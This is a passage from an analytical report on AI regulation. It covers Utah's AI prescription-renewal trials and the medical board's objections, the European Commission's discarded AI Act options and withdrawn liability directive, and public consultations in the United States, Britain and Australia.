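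The system asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other drugs, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It may renew 191 common drugs for up to 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4. A physician approves every renewal in the first phase. In later phases, physicians review renewals only afterwards, and eventually they review only a random sample.

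According to Dinsmore, the first phase covers at least 250 renewals in each class of drugs. That would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If physicians found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2 per cent,

or 120 dangerous renewals in every 10,000.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, 97 per cent of the recommendations had the support of at least one physician. Of the cases that the system referred to a physician, reviewers considered 31 per cent overly cautious. For every 100 requests, there were roughly two renewal recommendations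 that neither physician supported and nine unnecessary referrals.

The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they saw the system's recommendations before deciding, as the radiologists did when they performed badly. A stronger design would have some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation. The sample so far is small, and the state has commissioned an independent review.

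The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that the office had received no notice of a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. A critic quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) feared that the trial could harm patients and still produce poor data.

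In October the state approved three more health trials. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) describes them as eventually allowing treatment without human review. One lets the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system will prescribe by itself, and a physician will check its decisions daily.

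Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla trial raises federal questions, including whether the system is a medical device and whether only a licensed human may prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, pointed out in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet had to decide whether the company is liable for mistakes in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

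None of these trials gives the AI a licence, but they have led officials to list licensing as an option. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that the AI office prepared for the medical board, proposes four long-term models for discussion. In one, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules after that. Another set of slides, State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, notes that there are "no regulatory categories" for systems that behave like supervised or semi-autonomous practitioners. This gap exists because licensing was built around people, and the residency proposed to fill it is borrowed from the same system.

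### Protecting clients or protecting income

Professional bodies nearly always defend licensing as protection for clients, but it also protects their members from competition, and sometimes that motive is plain. When people without dental licences began whitening teeth in North Carolina, the state's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, ordered them to stop. The US Supreme Court noted in 2015 that most of the dentists who complained to the board were concerned about low prices and few mentioned harm to consumers. In 2002 the FTC and the Justice Department objected to the American Bar Association's draft definition of the practice of law because they thought it would needlessly restrict competition from people and software outside the profession. The association dropped the single definition and left the matter to the states.

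The motives behind the new AI laws are harder to determine. In Illinois, Representative Barbara Hernandez argued for protecting clients, comparing therapy chatbots to someone with no medical training diagnosing serious stomach pain, in a statement from Illinois House Democrats (2025). Supporters of California's law also cited patient safety. They included privacy groups and the attorney general as well as associations of doctors, nurses and therapists, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition. A ban on impersonating a doctor protects patients and barely restricts honest competitors, so support for it isn't evidence of whether protecting patients or limiting competition was the stronger motive.

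Utah provides a better test because the software there competes with clinicians for their work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In April it demanded an immediate suspension, writing that refills are "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" because each one requires a fresh assessment of the patient. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override safety. Eleven of the 14 members signed, all of them clinicians. The two public members listed in the board's June minutes did not sign, although they may have had other reasons for not doing so.

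The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials denied any financial interest, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also asked the board to help review the data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) then considered whether the system should need access to a patient's health records, and compared the system's information with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fairer than one with an ideal consultation, because the board's letter described what a refill should involve but gave no evidence of how often doctors meet that standard.

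One way to distinguish concern for patients from protection of income is to ask what evidence would change a professional body's mind. The board asked for a suspension "pending further discussion" and later joined a working group with the AI office, which fits a concern for patients. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a firmer position from the state's medical association, which does not believe that AI should replace care. The federation of state medical boards told the same meeting that its guidance treats AI only as a tool to assist a clinician. If no trial result could change those positions, protection of income becomes a more plausible explanation. However, some critics have no monopoly to defend. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urged readers to be wary of the state's approach even though he had proposed licensing AI himself.

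Client protection also has to include people who have no professional to consult. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

Another Utah trial may make the motives easier to tell apart. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the state is testing whether dental hygienists can use AI to make certain diagnoses without a dentist. The hygienist treating the patient is licensed, so dentists who object can't argue that the provider lacks a licence and will have to show that the diagnoses are worse.

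## Options the European Commission weighed, rejected or left out

Before proposing the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the European Commission compared ways of regulating AI in its *Impact Assessment* (2021) and gave reasons for rejecting most of the ideas it turned down. Its options did not include a licence for AI systems, which officials in Utah have listed as a possible model.

### The five options

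The Commission compared its options with a baseline in which the EU would pass no AI law, keep revising its general safety rules and encourage companies to write their own codes. Option 1 would have added a voluntary "Trustworthy AI" label for companies that met five requirements, covering data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Option 2 would have regulated AI sector by sector. Laws on toys and lifts would have gained their own clauses on AI, and hiring tools might have had a law like one New York City was then considering.

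Option 3 was a single law for all sectors, with most of its duties confined to high-risk systems. Option 3+, which the Commission chose, added voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. Option 4 would have applied the duties to every AI system.

| Option | Systems covered | Check before sale | Supervision after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Those whose providers join | Self-assessment, then a check by a national authority | Authorities responsible for the label |
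| 2. Sectoral acts | Those each act names | Whatever each act requires | Each sector's own authorities |
| 3. High-risk act | High-risk systems | Conformity assessment, plus public registration of stand-alone systems | Market surveillance authorities |
| 3+. High-risk act with codes | The same, plus others whose providers sign a code | As Option 3, plus self-assessment against the code | As Option 3; breaking a code counts as an unfair commercial practice |
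| 4. Act for all AI | All systems | As Option 3 | As Option 3 |

Options 3, 3+ and 4 shared one enforcement model, taken from product safety law, and differed mainly in how many systems it covered. Even the voluntary label used the same five requirements. Option 2 was the only alternative for those who thought product-style checks were wrong for a hiring tool. The European Commission said it could not estimate that option's costs because they depended on laws that nobody had drafted.

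The Commission estimated costs for the other options. Compliance under Option 3 would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system that cost €170,000 to develop. The total in 2025 would be between €100 million and €500 million under Option 3, and up to €3 billion under Option 4. Nearly all of that difference comes from an assumption that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, since the cost per system is the same. More civil society organisations opposed limiting new duties to high-risk systems than supported it, so there was real support for an act covering all AI, as in Option 4, even if few of these organisations were asking for a technical file on every low-risk system.

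The closest thing to a licence was a requirement for remote biometric identification, which means picking people out of a crowd by their faces or other physical traits. Anyone allowed to use it in public spaces would have needed prior authorisation. The Commission could evidently write an approval requirement into the options, but it did so for one controversial use, not for AI systems generally.

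The European Commission also left out enforcement by the EU alone, although it said its options could include that, national enforcement or a mixture of the two. None of the five options puts the EU alone in charge, and the 2021 list of rejected alternatives doesn't mention the possibility either. The law has since put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of some systems.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

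The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and experts recruited from outside, reviews its impact assessments. The department drafting the AI Act submitted the first version of its assessment on 18 November 2020, and the Board discussed it on 16 December. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains the Board's negative verdict. The Board found that the draft did "not present a complete set of options" and did not explain why some had been discarded. It also found that the draft concentrated on the legal form of each option and included too little about the content. The Board wanted a firm justification for the choice of four banned practices and a clearer account of how the AI Act would fit with a planned law on liability.

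One of the main complaints about the AI Act is that its drafters compared too few alternatives. This complaint first came from inside the Commission, four months before the proposal was made public.

The department resubmitted the document on 23 February 2021. In March the Board gave a positive opinion, noting "substantial changes and significant improvements". It still criticised the document for not properly justifying its cost figures. The Board attached the draft's summary of costs and benefits, which gives the costs to businesses in euros but lists the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". A comparison of this kind will always measure the costs of rules more precisely than the harm they prevent.

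In the published version, a short passage on discarded options begins with "No options were discarded from the outset", but a table then lists about twenty discarded alternatives. The sentence is accurate if it refers only to the five main options, because the alternatives in the table are variations within them. The European Commission assessed the main options for their effects on the market, companies' costs and fundamental rights. It discussed most of the variations in a paragraph or less, without comparing them in detail.

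The Board had just told the department to explain why it had discarded some options, and the department had about ten weeks to do so. Officials may have written some of the reasons after they had settled the design. The reasons could still be good, but they are weaker evidence of why the department discarded those options than notes made at the time would be.

### Why the Commission discarded them

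The European Commission rejected or left out at least five of the alternatives because another law, existing or planned, was supposed to deal with the problem. It left out a privacy requirement because the GDPR already covered privacy. It left the targeting of voters mainly to the proposed Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. It saw no need for a new duty to tell people about automated decisions, because data protection and consumer law had similar duties. A separate assessment of fundamental rights seemed unnecessary because users of high-risk systems would normally have to write a data protection impact assessment, which they could interpret broadly. The European Parliament had also asked for a requirement of effective redress, but the Commission thought this could be left to the planned liability law or to rights people already had.

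The older regimes made these ideas look redundant but did not block them, which is a mild form of path dependence. The redundancy argument holds only where the older law applies, and data protection law covers only personal data.

The European Commission rejected other options on their merits. It decided against a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public because the police could not then have used it when a terrorist attack was imminent. More than 60 civil society groups had asked for limits on predictive policing and on AI in welfare, border control and criminal justice. The Commission answered that its requirements would make such systems accurate and transparent enough, and that some could be beneficial. That answer assumes the technology will be used, which is also part of what Kaminski calls policy baggage.

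The Commission rejected requirements on environmental and social well-being, social responsibility and gender equality as too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into operation. Anyone drafting an enforceable duty might raise the same objection, but it is weaker here because the Act also requires engineers to test for risks to fundamental rights, which poses similar difficulties.

Critics of the Act rarely mention what may be the most important discarded option, which would have applied product-style checks only to AI that could threaten safety. For AI that mainly threatened fundamental rights, providers would have had to supply documents and information, and users would have had heavier duties to manage the risks. The Lisbon company would have had to explain its hiring tool, and the employer in Ghent would have had to do much more to make sure applicants were treated fairly.

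The European Commission answered this idea in one paragraph, saying that much depends on how a system is designed, and that users were already bound by fundamental rights law while the law had gaps for producers. That argument is reasonable, since an employer can do little about a tool trained on bad data. It also counts against the claim that the drafters never saw an alternative to the product template, because they considered one and rejected it for a reason unrelated to the convenience of existing forms.

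In other cases, the existing regime clearly did influence the choice. For AI inside products that already need an outside assessor, the European Commission kept that arrangement because the new law should "not disrupt but rather integrate into that system". It rejected a trust label for low-risk AI partly because buyers might confuse it with the CE mark. The reason it gave for letting most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves was instead that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. Businesses also preferred self-assessment to outside checks, so the choice is consistent with both practical judgement and lobbying.

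The Commission used ten criteria to decide which systems were high-risk, and one was whether people had effective legal remedies against the system. A system could therefore be high-risk partly because the people it harmed lacked effective remedies. This classification gave the provider more duties, but the rules were to work "without creating new rights".

### What the questionnaire let people answer

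The Commission had asked the public about AI rules in 2020, after publishing a White Paper, a document that sets out ideas for legislation. The consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June and drew 1,215 replies. The Commission's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the blank questionnaire. Most questions were multiple choice, many with a box for up to 500 characters of comment. Respondents could also attach a longer document.

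One question asked for the best way to ensure that AI is trustworthy. The choices were:

- self-assessment by the provider before sale
- assessment by an outside body before sale
- market surveillance after sale
- a combination of checks before and after sale
- another system, which the respondent could describe
- no opinion

In the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 62 per cent of respondents chose a combination, 28 per cent outside assessment, 21 per cent self-assessment and 3 per cent surveillance after sale alone. The figures add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose several answers. The impact assessment reports the 62 per cent next to its own choice of a combined system. But all four of the specific choices come from product safety law, and anyone who wanted a public agency to license AI, or a right for individuals to sue,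 had to type that into a box. The 62 per cent is therefore evidence of how respondents would arrange product-style checks, but provides very little evidence of whether they preferred them to something else.

The question on biometric identification was more open and included the option of a complete ban in public spaces, which 28 per cent of respondents chose. Another 29 per cent wanted no such use until the EU had specific rules or guidance. According to the European Commission, 55 per cent of individual citizens supported a ban, compared with 29 per cent of civil society organisations and 4 per cent each of businesses and public authorities. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure European public opinion. But the Commission asked about a ban directly and found substantial support, so it would be wrong to call its rejection of the ban a non-decision.

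Respondents also rated six possible requirements for high-risk AI. Seventy-two per cent gave "clear liability and safety rules" a rating of "very important", compared with 55 to 63 per cent for each of the other five. Those five became the requirements of the AI Act, but the top-rated one did not. The European Commission reports the ratings in the same part of the document where it adopts the five. It had already assigned liability to a separate law.

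The 72 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the item combined safety with compensation. A respondent who wanted strict safety rules and had no view on lawsuits would have given the same answer as one who wanted compensation. Adding those who answered "important" also narrows the lead to 91 per cent against 89. However, other answers confirm the interest in liability. The European Commission found that 61 per cent favoured revising the EU's product liability law to cover AI better, and 63 per cent favoured adapting national liability rules for at least some AI. Only 32 per cent of large companies supported revising the product liability law.

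In the Commission's consultation, 43 per cent of respondents agreed that new duties should be limited to high-risk AI and 31 per cent disagreed. (The consultation report's text and the impact assessment both give these figures, but a pie chart in the report swaps them.) Support for the limit was higher among businesses (55 per cent) than among citizens (39 per cent).

Some respondents proposed options that were not on the form. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 longer papers for the Commission. According to the European Commission, civil society groups repeatedly asked for an assessment of effects on human rights, and many wanted it for all AI. They also asked for a public register of automated decision systems and for effective remedies. Some academics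 suggested an algorithmic assessment modelled on the one in data protection law, a database of AI incidents, or a fund to compensate victims. A few respondents wanted a specialised agency for AI systems that keep learning after they are sold.

The Commission's proposal included a public database of stand-alone high-risk systems and a duty on providers to report serious incidents, so some unprompted ideas were adopted, or at least matched what officials already wanted. The list of discarded options includes the rights assessment but not the compensation fund or the specialised agency. Those two ideas were public before the list existed, but the consultation report mentions each only briefly, and officials may have ignored them because hardly anyone had asked for them.

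The Commission knew of foreign models, so ignorance can't explain the omissions either. Renda and colleagues described Canada's directive on automated decisions by government, a New Jersey bill that would have required impact assessments, and a German expert commission's five-level scale of risk, with a full or partial ban at the highest level. They also found that no country had yet tried a comprehensive law covering AI in all sectors, so the Commission had no foreign AI act to copy, though it was copying the method of its own product laws.

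### Which discarded ideas returned

The Commission proposes EU laws, but Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can amend them. They spent almost three years amending the AI Act. The table compares the main options the Commission discarded in 2021 with the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

| Alternative discarded in 2021 | In the enacted Act | Through whom |
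|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on remote biometric identification in public | No. Article 5 bans live use by police, except to find certain victims, prevent imminent threats or locate suspects in serious crimes | Parliament voted to ban all live use; governments insisted on the exceptions |
| Bans on predictive policing and individual crime risk assessments | Partly. Article 5 bans predicting that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits | Parliament |
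| Bans on AI in welfare, migration and border control | No. The Act treats many of these uses as high-risk | Nobody |
| Restrictions on targeting voters | Partly. Systems meant to influence votes are high-risk | Parliament |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes, in Article 27, mainly for public bodies and providers of public services | Parliament, narrowed by governments |
| Effective redress | Partly. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of some decisions | Parliament |
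| Notice to people subject to automated decisions | Yes, where a listed high-risk system makes or helps make the decision | Parliament |
| Providers decide whether their systems are high-risk | Partly. Article 6(3) lets providers of listed systems conclude that they are not | Parliament and governments |
| Environmental well-being | Mostly through voluntary codes | Parliament had wanted more binding duties |
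| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | No | Nobody |
| Product-style checks for safety risks only | No | Nobody |

The legislators did not keep to the Commission's list. Parliament restored something from most of the categories that civil society cared about, though usually in a narrower form. The enacted text, in the copy held by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists "affected persons" among those to whom the Act applies, which the 2021 proposal did not. The ban on crime prediction, like Article 22 of the GDPR, uses the word "solely", so police can still use a risk score to support an officer's assessment based on objective facts.

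However, the discarded options that later returned all left the product-law enforcement model unchanged. The two that would have changed it for hiring tools (outside assessment for every high-risk system and a separate regime for fundamental rights) did not return. This is another case of layering, and it suggests that the Commission's early choices mattered most for the structure of the law and much less for its list of rights and bans. The structure could also have survived because it fit well or because of political caution, since reopening it would have meant starting the negotiations again.

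### Article 6(3) and the provider's own judgement

In 2021 the European Commission decided against classification by providers, though the idea later returned. Each provider would have used general criteria in the law to decide whether its system was high-risk. The Commission acknowledged that this could catch dangerous uses that a fixed list missed, but it preferred the list because companies would otherwise face legal uncertainty and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them.

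The Act kept the list but lets providers avoid the high-risk rules in some cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a listed system is exempt if, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already completed. A program that converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify. The Lisbon company's tool would not, because it profiles the applicants it ranks, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

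So only half of the discarded idea came back. A provider can use its own judgement to take a listed system out of the rules, but it doesn't have to bring in a dangerous system that the list leaves out. The half that came back has the drawback the Commission predicted. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. In May, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still awaited another round of comments, and according to the draft, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

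The AI Omnibus made more of the Act depend on the provider's declared purpose, this time for AI inside products. The preamble in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) explains that software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for convenience or better performance does not count, so a lift maker avoids the high-risk rules for a program that only shortens waiting times.

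### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had left the question of redress to a separate law on liability. On 20 October 2020, Parliament asked for EU rules on civil liability for AI. It wanted operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance and to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. For other AI, it wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that an operator would be liable unless it could show it was not at fault.

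The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that in an ordinary claim, a victim usually has to prove damage, someone's fault, and a causal link between the two. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist and breaks her arm. The injury is easy to prove. To prove fault, she might need to show that the company trained the robot badly, and to prove causation, that better training would have prevented the swerve. Under Parliament's reversal of the burden of proof, the company would have to prove that it had taken proper care, whereas under strict liability it could be liable even if it had.

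The Commission compared three options. The first would make it easier for victims to prove their case. The second would add strict liability for certain dangerous uses, perhaps with compulsory insurance. The third, which it preferred, was to adopt the first and review later whether to add the second.

The Scrutiny Board again found the list of options too short. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), issued after a meeting on 6 April, approved the draft "with reservations". The draft did not explain why it left out Parliament's complete reversal of the burden of proof. If that option was unrealistic, the Board wrote, the department should demonstrate this in its section on discarded options. The Board also thought the first and third options were essentially the same, because the Commission could review any law later. That left two real choices, and the department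 did not want the more ambitious one.

The published document has a section on discarded measures and an annex on how the Commission took Parliament's resolution into account, so the department at least addressed the subject. Still, this was the second time in sixteen months that the Board had found an incomplete set of options in a draft on AI. The second draft dealt with civil liability, which makes it less likely that the habits of product safety officials alone explain the omissions. Departments that already prefer one option may tend to list few alternatives.

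The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The claimant would still normally have had to prove that the company was at fault.

According to figures the European Commission published with the opinion, liability insurance would cost an extra €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year across the EU. The value of the AI market would rise by €500 million to €1.1 billion, on the theory that clearer law and greater trust would encourage people to buy AI products. The Board was not persuaded. It observed that businesses, which were supposed to benefit, were less positive about the plan than other groups, and that member states had decided not to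 take part in the consultations designed for them.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, opposed the withdrawal. Path dependence explains part of this outcome, since liability law is old, differs between countries, and national governments are reluctant to give up control of it. The politics of the time probably explain more, because the Commission had turned towards cutting regulation to make European companies more competitive, and large companies had never wanted the directive. There was also a substantive argument for waiting, since the Commission had conceded in 2022 that no court case had yet raised the problems it was trying to solve.

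Some of what the 2020 respondents asked for has survived. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and makes some technically complex claims easier to prove. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, so the cyclist may have a claim against the robot's manufacturer. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination, so it doesn't help the applicant in Ghent. That applicant can still use employment discrimination law, which requires an employer to justify itself once the facts suggest discrimination, and can claim compensation under the GDPR if someone misused their data. But facts that suggest discrimination are hard to find, and the withdrawn directive's disclosure rules might have helped with that.

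The same 2025 programme announced the withdrawal of a proposed e-Privacy Regulation. In 2021, the European Commission had cited that proposal and the Digital Services Act as reasons to keep electoral campaigning off the high-risk list. Parliament had already added systems meant to influence votes to the list before the 2025 announcement. Nobody had made a similar addition for compensation, and the AI Omnibus of 2026 did not make one.

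## What consultations in the United States, Britain and Australia asked

The European questionnaire offered respondents answers drawn from product safety law. Officials in the United States, Britain and Australia mostly asked open questions, so anyone could propose a licence, a ban or a new regulator. But officials often narrowed the options afterwards by deciding which answers fell within the scope of their reports. The table lists five consultations that covered all sectors.

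| Consultation | Central question | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, March 2023 | Can existing regulators deal with AI by applying five shared principles? | Over 400 |
| US Commerce Department, April 2023 | Which audits, assessments and other measures would show that AI systems deserve trust? | About 1,440 |
| Australia, September 2024 | Which of three legal routes should make ten guardrails mandatory? | A few hundred |
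| White House, February 2025 | What should an AI action plan contain? | 10,068 published |
| White House, September 2025 | Which federal rules hinder AI? | 243 shortly before the deadline |

### An American request about audits

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on technology policy and does not regulate AI companies. It published 34 questions in the Federal Register (2023), beginning with "What is the purpose of AI accountability mechanisms such as certifications, audits, and assessments?" It later asked how often audits should happen, what they cost and which records companies should keep. NTIA also looked explicitly to older regimes, asking what lessons cybersecurity, privacy and finance could provide, and which parts of financial auditing would make useful models for AI.

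NTIA also left room for respondents to argue that audits were the wrong place to start. It asked whether such measures could have any effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, and whether the lack of a federal AI law was an obstacle. It acknowledged that in some contexts achieving the goal would mean not deploying AI at all, and it invited answers to questions it had not asked. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, used this freedom in its *NTIA Request for Comment* to call for enforceable legal standards and an international treaty on AI.

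According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), about 1,250 comments came from individuals and 175 from organisations, and an employee read every one. Of the organisations, 48 per cent were from industry, 37 per cent were advocacy groups and 15 per cent were research bodies.

NTIA left several of the subjects commenters raised most often to other institutions. It received many comments on copyright but said little about it, because the Copyright Office and the patent office were already studying it. More than 90 per cent of the organisations mentioned privacy, which NTIA left mainly to Congress. Many commenters wanted to know who would be liable when AI causes harm. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), calls that question "largely beyond the scope" and advises agencies to work with others on recommendations about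 it.

The European Commission had also left liability to a separate proposed law, which it later withdrew. NTIA had a better reason for leaving such questions to others, since it had no power over courts or copyright, and a report that tried to cover everything would probably have resolved very little. But in both cases, people seeking compensation had to look elsewhere.

Goodman's eight recommendations went beyond voluntary audits to include mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, and possibly national registries of high-risk uses and AI incidents. In January 2025, ten months after the report, President Trump revoked the executive order under which agencies were doing much of the related work. The change of government explains the revocation better than anything in the consultation questions does.

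### Britain asks about its existing regulators

Most of the 33 questions in Britain's 2023 white paper were about how to make the government's chosen arrangement work. The government asked whether the five principles would cover AI's risks if regulators applied them effectively, whether regulators should have a legal duty to take account of them, and which tasks central government should perform. It also asked what was missing from the principles and whether there were better ways to govern foundation models, the large models on which other products depend, so respondents could still argue for a different arrangement.

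Before the consultation, the government had considered a central AI regulator with new legal requirements for AI systems, an option included in the impact assessment published with the white paper. The white paper rejected a new regulator because it would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. That reason depends on the institutions Britain already had, so it is evidence of path dependence. It is also a practical judgement, since a bank that answered to both a financial regulator and an AI regulator might well receive conflicting instructions.

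Disagreement was clearest on redress. The British government asked whether people had adequate ways to contest harms from AI and get a remedy, and over half of respondents said they did not. The government's February 2024 response created no new right or complaints body. It kept the principles but imposed no legal duty to apply them, promised £10 million to build regulators' expertise, and asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. It also said that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once governments understood the risks better.

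Labour won the election that July and promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one. In October 2025 it asked for evidence on "AI Growth Labs", in which companies could test AI while the government temporarily relaxed particular rules. It asked which existing rules to relax, a change from 2023, when British officials had asked how existing regulators could control AI.

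Copyright shows how much a direct question can matter. It was a side issue in the British government's 2023 white paper, but in December 2024 the government held a separate consultation on copyright and AI. It listed several options, including requiring developers to get permission from rights holders in every case. More than 11,500 people and organisations replied.

### Australia's three routes

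In the first of its two consultations, a discussion paper published in June 2023, the Australian government asked about gaps in existing law, whether it should ban any high-risk uses, and whether respondents supported a risk-based approach or had a better one. It received more than 500 submissions, which together named at least ten legal frameworks that might need changes. In January 2024 the government replied that voluntary commitments were not enough and that it would consider mandatory safeguards.

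*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes Australia as following the EU's example. Australia also had a precedent at home, because its financial regulator began to adopt a risk-based approach in 1999. Fry's main objection to this model is that some AI technologies present uncertainty rather than risk, since nobody can calculate how likely a bad outcome is or how bad it would be. If Fry is right, officials are partly guessing when they sort uses into high and low risk.

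The proposals paper of September 2024 set out ten guardrails for high-risk AI. Among other things, companies would have to manage risks, test their systems, keep records, allow human oversight and let people challenge outcomes. The tenth guardrail was conformity assessment, as in EU product law. The government asked which of three legal routes would suit the guardrails best.

A company that sells a hiring tool in Australia would have to do much the same ten things under each of the three routes. Under the first, Parliament would add the guardrails to existing laws one by one, so the company might find them in workplace or discrimination law. Under the second, a framework law would define the guardrails once, and existing regulators would apply them through amended versions of their own laws. Under the third, a single AI Act would contain the guardrails, possibly with its own regulator.

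Like the European Commission's options, the three routes therefore differed more in form than in content. The Australian paper was more open in other respects. It asked whether to add or remove guardrails, whether to ban some uses, and whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model.

The government eventually chose none of the three options, so the official list did not stop ministers from doing less than it proposed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had finished checking existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 then relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them.

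Reliance on existing law looks like path dependence, but the politics had also changed. Ed Husic, the minister who proposed the guardrails, had lost his post in May 2025, and the government had become more concerned about productivity. Critics of the guardrails could also fairly argue that a new law might duplicate duties companies already had.

### Two requests from the White House

In February 2025, the White House asked for the highest-priority actions for an AI plan. The request had almost no structure, though it named possible topics, from chips and data centres to privacy, procurement and intellectual property. The executive order behind it had already set the aim of maintaining American dominance and removing barriers to it.

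*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes how respondents used this freedom to ask for different things. OpenAI, Google and several investors wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable audits for bias. A technology policy committee asked for redress for people harmed by AI systems, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted agencies to consult the public before adopting AI. Unlike most of the companies, Anthropic asked for compulsory tests of powerful models for national security risks.

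The action plan appeared in July 2025 with three executive orders, listed in IAPP's *AI in every home*, on "woke AI" in government, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI. The plan included neither enforceable bias audits nor a right to redress. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to prepare a federal framework that would override many of them, which was close to what the companies had requested. The consultation had asked an open question, but the aim in the executive order predicted fairly well which answers would succeed.

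The action plan called for a second request, on federal rules that hinder AI. In its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House science office (OSTP) argues, as critics of borrowed regulation do, that most existing regimes predate modern AI and rest on assumptions about systems that people operate. For example, they assume that someone can trace a decision to a human, that a person supervises the process, and that a product stays the same after testing.

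OSTP then asked six questions, all about barriers. Respondents could name the AI uses that federal rules prevented, cite the rules, and suggest waivers, exemptions or changes to the law. OSTP said that complete deregulation could not deliver AI's benefits, and it asked how to preserve the purpose of the rules. Old assumptions can also leave people without protection, as the tenant who asked a chatbot about chest pain found, but OSTP did not ask for examples of that kind of mismatch in any of the six questions.

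### What happens to ten thousand comments

*Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), a report by the law firm Mintz, gives the count a few days after the deadline. That figure was presumably incomplete, because in April 2025 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses and said it had removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. One respondent wrote in *White House OSTP AI Deregulation Public Comment Period Ends* (2025) that the collection ran to 18,480 pages.

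Carvão and colleagues instead used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify each comment by the type of sender and by its main and secondary "worldview". The six worldviews included "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "Public Interest AI". Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of sender about 99 per cent of the time and on the worldview about 85 per cent. This agreement is useful but doesn't show that either model was right, because both may be wrong in the same way. The researchers also corrected a few errors by hand and read 45 submissions closely.

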